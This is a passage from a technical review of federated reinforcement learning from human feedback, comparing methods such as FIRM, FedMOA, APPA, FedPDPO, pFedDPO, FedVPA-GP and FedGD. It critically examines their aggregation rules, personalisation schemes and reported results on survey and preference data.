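To measure personalisation, Fan and colleagues use the KL divergence $P_k$ between client $k$'s policy and the global one. They then bound the global policy's average intrinsic return, $J_g$, from below:

$$J_g \ge \frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k^0(\pi_k) - \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\text{total,max}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sqrt{P_k},$$

where $J_k^0(\pi_k)$ is the intrinsic return of client $k$'s own policy and $R_{\text{total,max}}$ the largest possible reward. The further the clients move from the global policy, the weaker the guarantee for the global policy becomes.

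The guarantee becomes meaningless even at a small divergence. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, returns lie between −10 and 10, and the penalty is larger than this entire range once the divergence exceeds 0.005.

Another theorem shows that personalisation grows at most in proportion to $\lambda^2$ and global performance falls at most in proportion to $\lambda$. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that global performance must fall. "Performance" here excludes human feedback, so a policy that gave up a little fluency to please its users would count as worse.

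### Film ratings and film reviews

One experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Ten randomly chosen users acted as clients, and a small neural network learned to predict whether each would give a film at least four stars. Average accuracy across five runs rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. At the end, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 across clients, so the shared model ranked films almost at random for at least one user.

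During training, a program rather than a person gave feedback by comparing each prediction with the user's recorded rating and marking it as too high, too low or about right. The feedback therefore added no information beyond the ratings, and the task involved no language model.

The IMDb experiment did train a language model, GPT-2, to write film reviews. Five clients held about 10,000 reviews each and ran PPO on the reward

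$$R_k = \lambda_k R_{\text{sentiment}} + (1-\lambda_k) R_k^0,$$

where a sentiment classifier supplied the first part and the language model's own log-probability, a measure of fluency, the second. The weights $\lambda_k$ were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. After roughly 1,500 samples it was higher than with centralised training, in a single run.

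The combined reward follows sentiment more closely for clients with a larger $\lambda_k$. Fan and colleagues present this as evidence of personalisation, but the reward formula guarantees it whatever the model writes. All the clients also rewarded the same sentiment and fluent text, and differed only in how they weighted the two. Their weights average 0.5, so if their reviews are alike, the global objective is the same as that of a single developer who weights both parts equally.

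### FIRM: several objectives on each client

A client may itself have competing aims, such as making answers both helpful and harmless. Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, let the client settle the conflict before it reports to the server. For each of $M$ objectives, the client computes a separate PPO gradient $g_j$. It then chooses weights $\lambda_j$ that are not negative, add up to one and minimise

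$$\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j g_j\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j^2,$$

and takes a step in the combined direction. After several steps, it sends its adapters to the server for averaging. If the server settled the conflict instead, each client would have to send $M$ gradients.

Without the second term, this is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which searches for a step that improves every objective. If the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness are 2 and −1 along a single parameter, the algorithm weights them by ⅓ and ⅔, and the step is zero because any movement would make one objective worse. Such a point is called Pareto stationary.

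The second term keeps the weights from changing abruptly. With gradients of 1.0 and 1.1, the unregularised method puts all the weight on the smaller one. If noise reverses the two values on another client, that client puts all its weight on the other objective. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, so the clients stay closer together. The unregularised difference in weights is harmless in this example because both clients take a step of 1.0, but it is harmful when the gradients also point in different directions.

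Nourzad and colleagues call this effect "disagreement drift", but the disagreement is between noisy calculations, and it occurs even if all clients want the same thing. They prove that a simplified version of FIRM approaches a Pareto stationary point, up to error terms that include the differences between clients. The objectives in that result are averages over all clients, so a step can improve average helpfulness and average harmlessness while making the model worse for one client.

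The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, eight clients and 16 rounds. Public reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness between 0 and 1. FIRM reached higher helpfulness than FedCMOO, in which the server chooses one set of weights for everybody, with similar harmlessness. A further test added conciseness as a third objective:

| Objective | Before training | FedCMOO | FIRM |
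|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Harmlessness | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Conciseness | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Nourzad and colleagues write that FedCMOO maximised conciseness at the expense of the other two objectives, but FIRM scored higher on conciseness as well. Harmlessness improved only slightly with either method.

In the test that came closest to giving clients different preferences, half of them used another reward model for helpfulness. Training proceeded almost as before. But both reward models were built to recognise helpful answers and probably agree on most of them. A harder test would have paired a client that wanted brief refusals with one that wanted detailed advice.

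### FedMOA: different rewards for a shared task

In *FedMOA*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) deliberately give clients different rewards. The clients train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. This average replaces PPO's value function, so each client stores and trains one fewer network.

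All clients in the experiments reward correct answers to mathematics or programming problems. Some also reward a certain output format, others the right number of tags, a suitable length or a lack of repetition. A client raises a reward's weight when successive gradients for that reward point the same way and lowers the weight when they point in opposite directions. The server groups clients by task and gives more influence to those with a low weight on accuracy, on the assumption that they have nearly finished learning to be accurate. A client with an accuracy weight of 0.3 gets almost four times the influence of one with a weight of 0.5.

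That assumption is doubtful because a client's accuracy gradients may also fluctuate because it is failing to learn, and this lowers the weight. In the training curves for GSM8K, the accuracy weight rises as the client masters the format, so a client that has moved on to harder learning could lose influence.

The table compares FedMOA with plain averaging, using Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

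| Clients | Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same rewards | Plain averaging | 73.3 | 64.5 | 54.9 |
| | FedMOA | 73.7 | 66.9 | 54.9 |
| Same data, different rewards | Plain averaging | 72.9 | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| | FedMOA | 74.9 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
| Different data and rewards | Plain averaging | 72.3 | 62.6 | 50.6 |
| | FedMOA | 72.4 | 64.8 | 52.4 |

FedMOA's largest gain in the results was 2.4 points, on MATH, slightly more than the published claim of up to 2.2, and it occurred when all clients had the same rewards. Different rewards alone did little damage to plain averaging and coincided with a higher score on MATH. On HumanEval, a gain of 1.8 points is three problems out of 164. These results provide little evidence that FedMOA reconciles conflicting rewards, though it may well be a better training method.

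*Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses Group Relative Policy Optimization for mathematical reasoning and gives more weight to clients whose rewards vary more.

### Scoring the answers of one policy

In the other design, the groups never train the language model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, from December 2025, and APPA, which Srewa and colleagues published in April 2026, both follow this procedure:

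1. The server has the current policy answer a batch of questions and sends the answers to all groups.
2. Each group scores every answer with a local copy of PluralLLM, the jointly trained predictor of survey answers.
3. Each group returns one number per answer.
4. The server combines the groups' numbers into a single reward per answer and updates the policy with PPO.

For a batch of 96 answers, a group returns 96 numbers, which is far less data than a set of adapters. But every group has to be available at each update, because the policy that generates the answers keeps changing.

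Let $r_g$ be the score from group $g$, and $N$ the number of groups. The server can combine the scores in several ways:

- The average rule uses $\frac{1}{N}\sum_g r_g$.
- The minimum rule uses the lowest score.
- The maximum rule uses the highest score.
- An adaptive rule gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low, and updates these weights during training.

Suppose three groups give response $a$ the scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and response $b$ the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.5).

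| Rule | Response $a$ | Response $b$ | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.57 | $a$ |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | $b$ |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | $a$ |
| Weights of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.55 | $b$ |

If the other two groups split the remaining weight equally, response $b$ wins when the third group has more than 43% of the total.

The minimum rule uses the lowest group score for each answer separately. If one group gives the lowest score on half of the questions and another group on the rest, the reward alternates between their scores, although neither group is worse served overall. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by optimizing for the group with the lowest expected reward across all prompts.

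### How the adaptive rule sets its weights

APPA keeps a running record $h_g$ of each group's scores. After every update, the new record is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's latest average score. The weights for the next update are

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}.$$

A group whose record is 0.07 below the others' gets twice the weight of each of them, as in the example's weights of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). A group 0.2 below gets more than seven times the weight of each.

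The server doesn't simply add up the weighted scores. It calculates

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \exp(\alpha_g r_g)\Big),$$

which gives 0.170 for response $a$ and 0.184 for response $b$, so $b$ still wins. The formula derives from a family of rules that can move from the minimum through the average to the maximum. Its exponents are positive, and in that family positive exponents lean towards the maximum. For equal weights, APPA's formula therefore slightly favours answers that some groups love over answers that all find acceptable. The protection for badly served groups comes entirely from the weights.

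When the groups' scores are already similar, the server goes back to the plain average. To check this, it calculates PluralLLM's fairness index for each question and averages the results. The threshold was 0.9 in the 2025 evaluation and 0.99 in APPA.

### The 2025 evaluation

The systematic evaluation trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with each country as a group. One question was whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the European Union. In one task, the model assigned a probability to every answer option, and in the other it ranked the options.

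The prompt doesn't name a country, so the model gives all groups the same output. If 80% of people in one country choose the first of two options and 20% do in another, no output matches both. If the score is one minus the difference in shares, an even split scores 0.7 in each country. An 80/20 answer scores 1.0 in the first country and 0.4 in the second, which is the same average. With three countries like the first and two like the second, the 80/20 answer would score higher under the average rule, but the even split would still score higher under the minimum rule.

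For the probability task, the evaluation recommends the adaptive rule with rewards based on either cosine similarity or Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between options and how far. But before reinforcement learning, the model's fairness index was already 0.97 for cosine similarity and 0.98 for Wasserstein distance. Both are above the threshold of 0.9, so the adaptive rule probably acted as a plain average throughout. This would explain why the adaptive rule and plain averaging led to the same worst-group scores on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings. Both scored 0.19 with the cosine reward and 0.21 with the Wasserstein reward.

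The Wasserstein and KL rewards also have a problem because the published formulas define them as distances, for which lower is better. Unless the code reversed the values, the "minimum" rule used the score of the best-served group, which needed help least.

The ranking task avoids both problems. It uses a Borda score that gives credit for every option in exactly the right place, with more credit for higher places. For four options, the places are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When the training reward was this score, the results were:

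| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average score and fairness index, but plain averaging gave the worst group a slightly higher score. The text of the evaluation lists 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but the table shows that this figure is the average over groups.

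### APPA

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA with Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). They kept the Pew questions, which they call GlobalQA, and added OpinionQA (OQA), whose groups are parts of the American population such as men, Protestants or people in the South. They scored the probability task by Jensen-Shannon similarity on GlobalQA and Wasserstein similarity on OQA, and higher is now better for both. Each cell below gives the average over groups, followed by the worst group's score.

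| Task | Model | Before reinforcement learning | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, probabilities | Gemma 2 | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | Gemma 2 | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
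| OQA, probabilities | Gemma 2 | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OQA, ranking | Gemma 2 | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves worst-group alignment by up to 28% over averaging. The 28% comes from Gemma 2 on the GlobalQA ranking task, where the worst group scored 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. The original Gemma model scored 0.434 before the researchers tuned it, so most of the gain comes from avoiding the harm that averaging did. APPA improved on the original model by 6%. In six of the other seven rows of results, its gain over averaging is below 6%.

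APPA lost several comparisons, all on OQA. On the probability task with Qwen3, its average was 0.780, against 0.823 for the minimum rule. On the ranking task, the minimum rule gave the worst group a higher score than APPA did with Llama 3.2 (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen3 (0.237 against 0.230), and the average rule had a higher average than APPA with Gemma 2.

For Gemma 2 and Qwen3, the worst group's ranking score on OQA was also slightly lower after APPA than before reinforcement learning. A random ranking of four options would score 0.25 on average, so the model barely captured the worst group's ranking. Weighting can't do much here. If the training scores resembled the test scores, APPA gave Gemma 2's worst group more than six times a typical group's weight, and the group still gained almost nothing.

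The average rule trains directly for the highest average score, yet APPA's average is higher in seven of the eight rows. This should not happen on the training questions if both runs had reached their optimum. Part of APPA's lead may come from how PPO responds to differently shaped rewards, or from chance, which is hard to rule out because the published scores have no error bars.

The measures of fairness also disagree. On GlobalQA's probability task, the fairness index rose from about 0.94 to above 0.999 with APPA, but the gap between Gemma 2's average and worst-group scores grew from 0.007 to 0.018. Every group's score can rise while the groups move further apart, and the index doesn't show this because it compares groups question by question. The index also has an odd pattern on this task. In eight of nine comparisons, across three models and three measures, it is 0.030 lower under averaging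 than under the minimum rule. Srewa and colleagues don't explain why such different runs have the same gap.

### Who counts as a group

All of these rules need a list of groups, and the list affects the result. If the third group in the example registered as two clients with identical views, the average score would be 0.50 for response $a$ and 0.55 for response $b$. The average rule would then choose $b$, although nobody's opinion had changed. The minimum rule's choice would stay the same.

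People who are not listed as a group have no protection. If 90% of a group's members would score an answer 0.8 and the others 0.2, the group's average is 0.74 and the group looks well served. The groups in OQA also overlap. A Protestant man in the South belongs to at least three groups, and his views count in each. An adaptive rule that raises the weight of one group therefore also raises the influence of its members' views in the others.

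### Scores on different scales

The survey experiments use the same reward formula for all groups, with scores from 0 to 1. But reward models trained on preference pairs lack the common zero that MaxMin-RLHF needs, and their units can also differ. Suppose the third group's model adds 0.6 to all its scores, so that response $a$ gets 0.7 and response $b$ gets 1.1. The average rule still selects $a$, but the minimum rule switches from $b$ to $a$ because the lowest score for $b$ is 0.6. If the third group's original scores double instead, to 0.2 for $a$ and 1.0 for $b$, the minimum rule still selects $b$, but the average rule switches from $a$ to $b$.

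Under APPA's weights, a group that scores everything 0.1 lower gets 2.7 times as much weight, even if its members are just as satisfied as those of other groups. The server could remove such differences by rescaling each group's scores to the same mean and spread, but this would also remove the information about which group is worse off, which the minimum and adaptive rules need. Both rules also assume that groups score honestly, since a group can gain influence by reporting lower scores.

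### Survey answers and written answers

A model that does well in these experiments is good at estimating a blend of survey results, which is different from writing answers the groups would like. Someone who thinks Germany has too much influence in the European Union may still want a chatbot to present several views, and two people who give the same survey answer may want different explanations of it.

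The evidence is indirect even as a test of survey prediction. PluralLLM supplies both the training rewards and the evaluation targets, partly because many countries lack answers to some questions. If it mispredicts a country's answers, the language model scores well for repeating the mistake. A comparison with held-out survey answers, where these exist, would reveal such errors.

Srewa and colleagues leave long written answers to future work and consider how to design group rewards for them an open problem. Each group would need either a reward model for text or people to read the answers during training. The rules for combining the groups' scores would work the same way, but the scores would be noisier and would no longer be guaranteed to share a scale.

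## Personalised models and reward models

A server trains one model regardless of how it combines its groups' scores, so everybody gets the same answer to the same prompt. With personalised methods, clients train part of the model together and each keep another part local, so two clients with opposite preferences can get different answers.

### Shared features and private choices

Suppose that clients differ only in whether they want simple or expert explanations. Client $i$'s reward for a response is then

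$$r_i(x,y) = s_i\, u(x,y),$$

where $u$ measures how simple the explanation is, and $s_i$ is $+1$ for clients who like simple ones and $-1$ for the others. A model needs many examples to learn $u$, and every client's pairs can help because they all contrast simple and expert answers. The sign $s_i$ is the client's own, and very few pairs reveal it. If a client picks the kind of answer it prefers in 90% of comparisons, a majority of three comparisons gives the right sign with a probability of 97%.

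FedAvg averages the signs $s_i$ along with everything else, so they cancel. A client that trains alone keeps its sign but has to learn $u$ from only its own pairs. Personalised methods try to share $u$ and keep $s_i$ local, and they differ mainly in which part of the model they keep private. FedRLHF gives clients little ability to keep $s_i$ local, since they start every round from the averaged policy.

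### FedPDPO: private output layers

In *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), clients share a LoRA adapter on a frozen model, as in FedDPO, but each client keeps three modules at the end of the model private. A bottleneck adapter compresses and re-expands the adapted model's output features, which lets the client adjust the balance between shared and local information. A language-model head turns the result into token probabilities, and a reward head turns it into a single score for the whole response.

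In each round, the client freezes the shared adapter and trains its private modules, then freezes those and trains the adapter. It uploads only the adapter.

The reward head is there because of a weakness of DPO. DPO's reward is implicit in the language model's probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that it ranks responses poorly when they differ from the training data. They therefore add an explicit reward to the margin:

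$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{DPO}} + w\,s\,\Delta_{\text{head}}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{average of } |\Delta_{\text{DPO}}|}{\text{average of } |\Delta_{\text{head}}|}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$ is the usual difference between the two log-ratios, and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the difference between the reward head's scores. The factor $s$ puts them on the same scale, and the weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

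It is not obvious why this should improve the language model. Let $s = 4$ and $w = 1.5$, and take a pair with $\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = -1$ and $\Delta_{\text{head}} = 0.5$. The combined margin is 2, so the pair counts as correctly ranked in the loss, although the language model still ranks it wrongly. The reward head is not used to generate answers or in the test, which checks whether the language model gives the preferred response a higher log-probability. Any benefit must be indirect, perhaps because training the reward head improves the features that both heads use. Zhu and colleagues prove that adding a correction to the margin still gives a valid Bradley-Terry probability, but this does not show that the reward generalises better.

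The results are nevertheless good. All the experiments trained DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) with DPO, and the figures are percentages of test pairs.

| Method | Film reviews, 10 clients | Secure code, 11 clients | Three datasets, 3 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.45 | 84.09 | 68.30 |
| Best other personalised method | 80.43 | 88.25 | 70.61 |
| FedPDPO | 85.23 | 92.80 | 73.44 |

Removing the reward head lowered accuracy on film reviews to 81.94%, and removing the bottleneck adapter lowered it to 82.44%. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), FedPDPO outperformed the best competing method by 2.4 points on the three datasets.

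None of these tests includes clients with conflicting preferences. The film-review clients all prefer positive text, but Zhu and colleagues gave some of them pairs with an obvious winner and others pairs that are nearly tied. The code clients all prefer secure programs, each in a different programming language. In the last test, the clients hold question-answering, Python and general instruction data. The experiments show that private modules help clients whose tasks differ.

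Zhu and colleagues also present the three-dataset results as evidence of an advantage over isolated training, but the main comparisons include no client that trained alone. Each of the three clients had at least about 9,000 pairs and might have done well on its own.

The study also provides some evidence on the adapter size needed for DPO. Average accuracy over five settings rose from 86.5% with rank 4 to 88.6% with rank 64. Zhu and colleagues report that it dipped to 86.83% at rank 16, but the five scores they list for that rank average 87.23%, slightly above the 87.16% for rank 8. They chose rank 8 to reduce communication.

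### pFedDPO: private adapters on an averaged model

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) does the reverse. In its method, pFedDPO, the clients train and average the entire base model, and each keeps its LoRA adapter private. Each client trains the base model and its adapter together, uploads the change in the base model, and restores its own adapter in the next round.

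This gives up the main practical advantage of adapters, because clients upload an update for every parameter of the base model in every round. Clients also have to store their adapters between rounds, and after a long absence, a client's adapter would no longer match the updated base model.

The benefit is supposed to be faster convergence. Jiang's bound for FedDPO contains a term for the differences between clients' gradients, $\kappa^2$. Jiang and Sarkar replace it with $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$, which measures the differences that remain once each client has fitted its adapter as well as possible, and add a term for adapters that are not fully trained. $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is smaller than $\kappa^2$ only under an additional condition. The proof also applies Jiang's theorem directly, so it relies on the same unproven drift term.

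In the experiments, five clients, each with 120 pairs of Reddit answers, trained DistilGPT-2 for 80 rounds. pFedDPO and FedDPO had about the same loss and accuracy, but pFedDPO had a lower gradient norm (the size of the average loss's gradient with respect to the shared parameters). By the end, pFedDPO ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, ranging from 75% to 85% across clients, but these were the pairs it had trained on.

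A low gradient norm is weak evidence that clients get better answers. It means only that small changes to the shared parameters would hardly lower the loss. Suppose client 1's loss is zero when $\theta + \phi_1 = 10$ and client 2's is zero when $\theta + \phi_2 = -10$, where $\theta$ is shared and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are private. Adjusting the private parameters can bring both losses and the shared gradient to zero, even if $\theta$ is random and the clients have learned nothing from each other.

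Memorisation has a similar effect. A pair with a large positive margin contributes almost nothing to the DPO gradient, so a model that has memorised its 600 training pairs has a small gradient even if it ranks new pairs badly. In Jiang and Sarkar's comparison of adapter sizes, rank 4 had the highest accuracy, about 82%, and the highest gradient norm.

Jiang and Sarkar also report that differences between clients' gradients shrank by 85% to 90% during training. Gradients usually shrink as a model fits its data, and the differences shrink with them. They acknowledge that training progress explains part of the drop, and they tracked the differences only for pFedDPO. A better test would compare pFedDPO's accuracy on held-out pairs from each client with that of a FedDPO model that each client had fine-tuned.

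### FedVPA-GP: a vector for each client's preferences

A model can also share nearly all its parameters and take a description of the client as an input. In FedVPA-GP, Koo and colleagues use a vector $z$ of 32 numbers for this. It is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the model has to infer it from the client's choices. The approach, called variational preference learning, comes from centralised training. It works as follows:

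1. A frozen language model turns the preferred and the rejected response into vectors, and the client subtracts one from the other. The difference should reflect the client's taste more than the topic.
2. An encoder converts this difference into a normal distribution over $z$. The mean is the best guess about the client's preferences, and the variance expresses the uncertainty.
3. The client draws a $z$ from the distribution. A small network converts it into an adjustment to the scores that a FedBis-style selector gives to options "A" and "B".

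The server averages the clients' encoders and selectors. It then tunes one language model with DPO, using the selector to label new answers. The model takes $z$ as an extra input.

#### Why the vector collapses

Each client minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_i}\Big[\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log p(\text{choice} \mid z)\Big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p),$$

where $q_i$ is the encoder's distribution for client $i$ and $p$ is the prior, the distribution of $z$ before anyone has seen the client's data. Normally $p$ is a standard normal distribution. The KL term penalises a description that departs from this default.

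When a client has little data, the KL penalty outweighs the benefit of encoding the client's type in $z$. Shifting the mean of $z$ from 0 to 2 in one dimension, with a variance of 1, adds 2 to the KL divergence. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that knowing the client's type lowers the loss by 0.1 per pair. With 100 pairs, the loss falls by 10, which is more than the penalty. With 10 pairs, it falls by only 1, so training leaves $q_i$ at the prior. The vector is then just noise, a failure known as posterior collapse. A client with only one kind of preference also has no contrasts in its own data for $z$ to explain, and training can fit its pairs by changing the shared parameters instead.

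#### Three countermeasures

Koo and colleagues first replace the standard normal prior with a population prior, a weighted mixture of the distributions that other clients reported in the previous round:

$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

If half the mixture's weight is on clients with a mean of 2 and half on clients with a mean of −2, the penalty for a shift to 2 is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ instead of 2. In the example with 10 pairs, the benefit of the shift would now exceed its penalty.

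The cost falls further if the client puts more weight on similar peers. Picking one peer is a discrete choice, through which gradients cannot flow. The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces it with

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\pi_j$ is a learned preference for peer $j$ and $g_j$ is random noise. A small temperature $\tau$ puts almost all the weight on one peer, and a large one spreads it out. The weights change smoothly with $\pi_j$, so the client can learn them by gradient descent. It keeps its $\pi_j$ values private.

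A population prior can't prevent collapse if every client's distribution has collapsed, because the mixture is then at zero too. An orthogonality loss therefore pushes the groups apart. The server sorts the clients' means into equal-sized clusters and assigns each cluster a prototype vector. One term penalises the distance between each client's $z$ and its cluster's prototype, and another keeps the prototypes orthogonal.

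The clear separation of the two groups in Koo and colleagues' plots therefore comes partly from the experimental setup. They also chose two prototypes because the data contained two groups.

#### Results on HH-RLHF

Half of the clients held only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half held only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o compared the tuned models' answers with those of a frozen baseline. FedVPL is the federated variant without the population prior or the orthogonality loss. Each cell gives the win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness, in percent.

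| Model and clients | FedDPO | FedBiscuit | FedVPL | FedVPA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (0.5B), 10 clients | 48.1 / 77.3 | 48.9 / 75.1 | 62.2 / 84.6 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
| Qwen-2 (0.5B), 100 clients | 41.5 / 67.2 | 42.3 / 69.4 | 53.1 / 77.3 | 55.2 / 82.3 |
| Gemma (2B), 10 clients | 52.3 / 83.1 | 51.7 / 82.5 | 66.8 / 89.2 | 73.2 / 96.3 |
| Gemma (2B), 100 clients | 41.2 / 75.3 | 43.4 / 76.1 | 53.3 / 80.4 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

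FedVPA-GP did best in every comparison, and it kept its lead over FedBiscuit when one group made up 80% of the clients. But FedVPL already beat FedBiscuit by 10 to 15 points in helpfulness, which was most of FedVPA-GP's lead on that measure. If the vector in FedVPL had fully collapsed, FedVPL would have been a single shared model and could not have gained from personalisation, so either the collapse was partial or something else in the training accounts for the gain.

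Koo and colleagues describe FedVPA-GP as robust when clients have less data. Its harmlessness held up better than FedDPO's as the number of clients rose from 10 to 100, but its helpfulness with Qwen-2 fell by 11 points, compared with 7 for FedDPO.

In the published formula, the adjustment to the scores for "A" and "B" depends on $z$ but not on the two responses, so a fixed $z$ can create a bias towards one position but can't reverse a preference. Suppose the selector favours the helpful response by 1 point, but for a harmlessness client it should prefer the other one. Subtracting 2 points from A's score gives the right choice when the helpful response is A. When the helpful response is B, the same adjustment makes the selector favour it by 3 points instead of 1.

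During training, the encoder's input includes which response the client preferred in the pairs the selector has to predict, so $z$ can encode the answer. A client's average vector does not contain the answers for new pairs. The code may connect $z$ to the responses in a way that the formula omits. If it does not, the gains must come from something else.

### One starting point or one per group

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to fine-tune a copy on the client's preference pairs. FedBiscuit's clusters suggest that each preference group should start from its own model, and Kim and colleagues tested whether that is necessary.

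On their benchmark of 40 clients with opposed tastes in style, a single FedAvg model performed at chance, but after ten local steps it slightly outperformed separate models for the true groups. Their explanation, which matches the split between $u$ and $s_i$, is that all the clients learn to recognise the style, so averaging preserves that knowledge while their opposite preferences cancel. The averaged model can therefore distinguish the styles but has no strong preference between them. The pairs it ranked wrongly had an average margin of only −2.3, and ten steps corrected 92% of them. The group models' errors had an average margin of −12.4, and ten steps corrected 26%.

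A centralised model trained on the pooled data also started at about 50%, but reached only 52% after ten steps. An earlier version of the study, a chapter in the thesis *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (defended in December 2025), compared FedAvg with centralised training using different numbers of local steps. The two performed similarly with one local step per round, and FedAvg's advantage grew as clients trained longer before averaging. Long local training normally causes harmful client drift, but here it may help because each client learns the style from consistent labels before the server averages the models.

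#### When one side is larger

The thesis concludes that a single starting point is best even when the groups differ in size, whereas the later study finds that unequal groups cause problems. The group sizes can explain the different findings. The thesis used groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, so each side of both style contrasts had 20 clients. Kim and colleagues later used groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, so 30 clients preferred elementary explanations and 10 preferred PhD-level ones.

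With that imbalance, 200 rounds of FedAvg produced a model that strongly favoured the majority's style. Its errors had an average margin of −27, and its accuracy after ten local steps was 62%. Drawing at least one client from each group in every round raised that accuracy to 92%.

A real server would not know the groups. The resulting method, FedGD, finds them first:

1. For half of the rounds, the server trains several reward models. Every 20 rounds, it regroups the clients by validation loss, as in FedBiscuit, and resets all the models to a common reference.
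2. The server then fixes the groups and trains one new reward model. It draws clients so that every group is equally likely to take part, and gives each participating group equal weight in the average.
3. Each client fine-tunes a copy of this model.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, with 80 local steps for the synthetic clients and 240 for the 34 human labellers of Reddit summaries. "Local" means each client trained an adapter alone.

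| Starting point | Synthetic, equal groups | Synthetic, unequal groups | Human labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 49.2 → 58.1 | 50.3 → 58.7 | 51.2 → 54.6 |
| Centralised | 51.8 → 55.4 | 56.0 → 62.6 | 58.1 → 61.0 |
| FedBiscuit | 68.8 → 71.5 | 78.5 → 80.8 | 59.1 → 57.1 |
| FedAvg | 50.4 → 94.7 | 55.6 → 93.8 | 60.8 → 63.0 |
| FedGD | 49.2 → 94.3 | 55.0 → 93.8 | 60.6 → 64.4 |

These runs lasted 400 rounds, and the extra training removed most of the problem with unequal groups. FedGD led FedAvg by about 2 points after 10 local steps, but the two were level after 80, so balancing the groups mainly saves time.

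FedGD does not need to find the groups exactly. With only two reward models in the first stage, it separated elementary from PhD-level clients but did not separate clients by humour. Accuracy after ten steps was still 91% because humour was already balanced.

For the human labellers, FedGD gave 24 more correct answers than FedAvg out of 1,700, in a single training run. It also led by 1.8 points with a larger Qwen model and by 0.9 with Gemma-2B. One shared starting point seems to be enough, but it is uncertain whether balancing the groups helps outside the synthetic data.

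A personalised reward model only ranks answers. It affects what the client reads only if the system uses it to choose among several answers from a shared language model, or to tune a language model for that client.

### What a new client has to do

The four designs make different demands on a client that joins after training.

| Method | Shared | Specific to the client | How a new client can start |
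|---|---|---|---|
| FedPDPO | LoRA adapter | Output layer, reward head, bottleneck adapter | Download the adapter and train the private modules |
| pFedDPO | Whole base model | LoRA adapter | Download the model and train an adapter |
| FedVPA-GP | Encoder, selector, language model | Preference vector | Run the encoder on its pairs, with no training |
| FedGD | Reward model | Fine-tuned copy | Fine-tune the reward model for a few steps |

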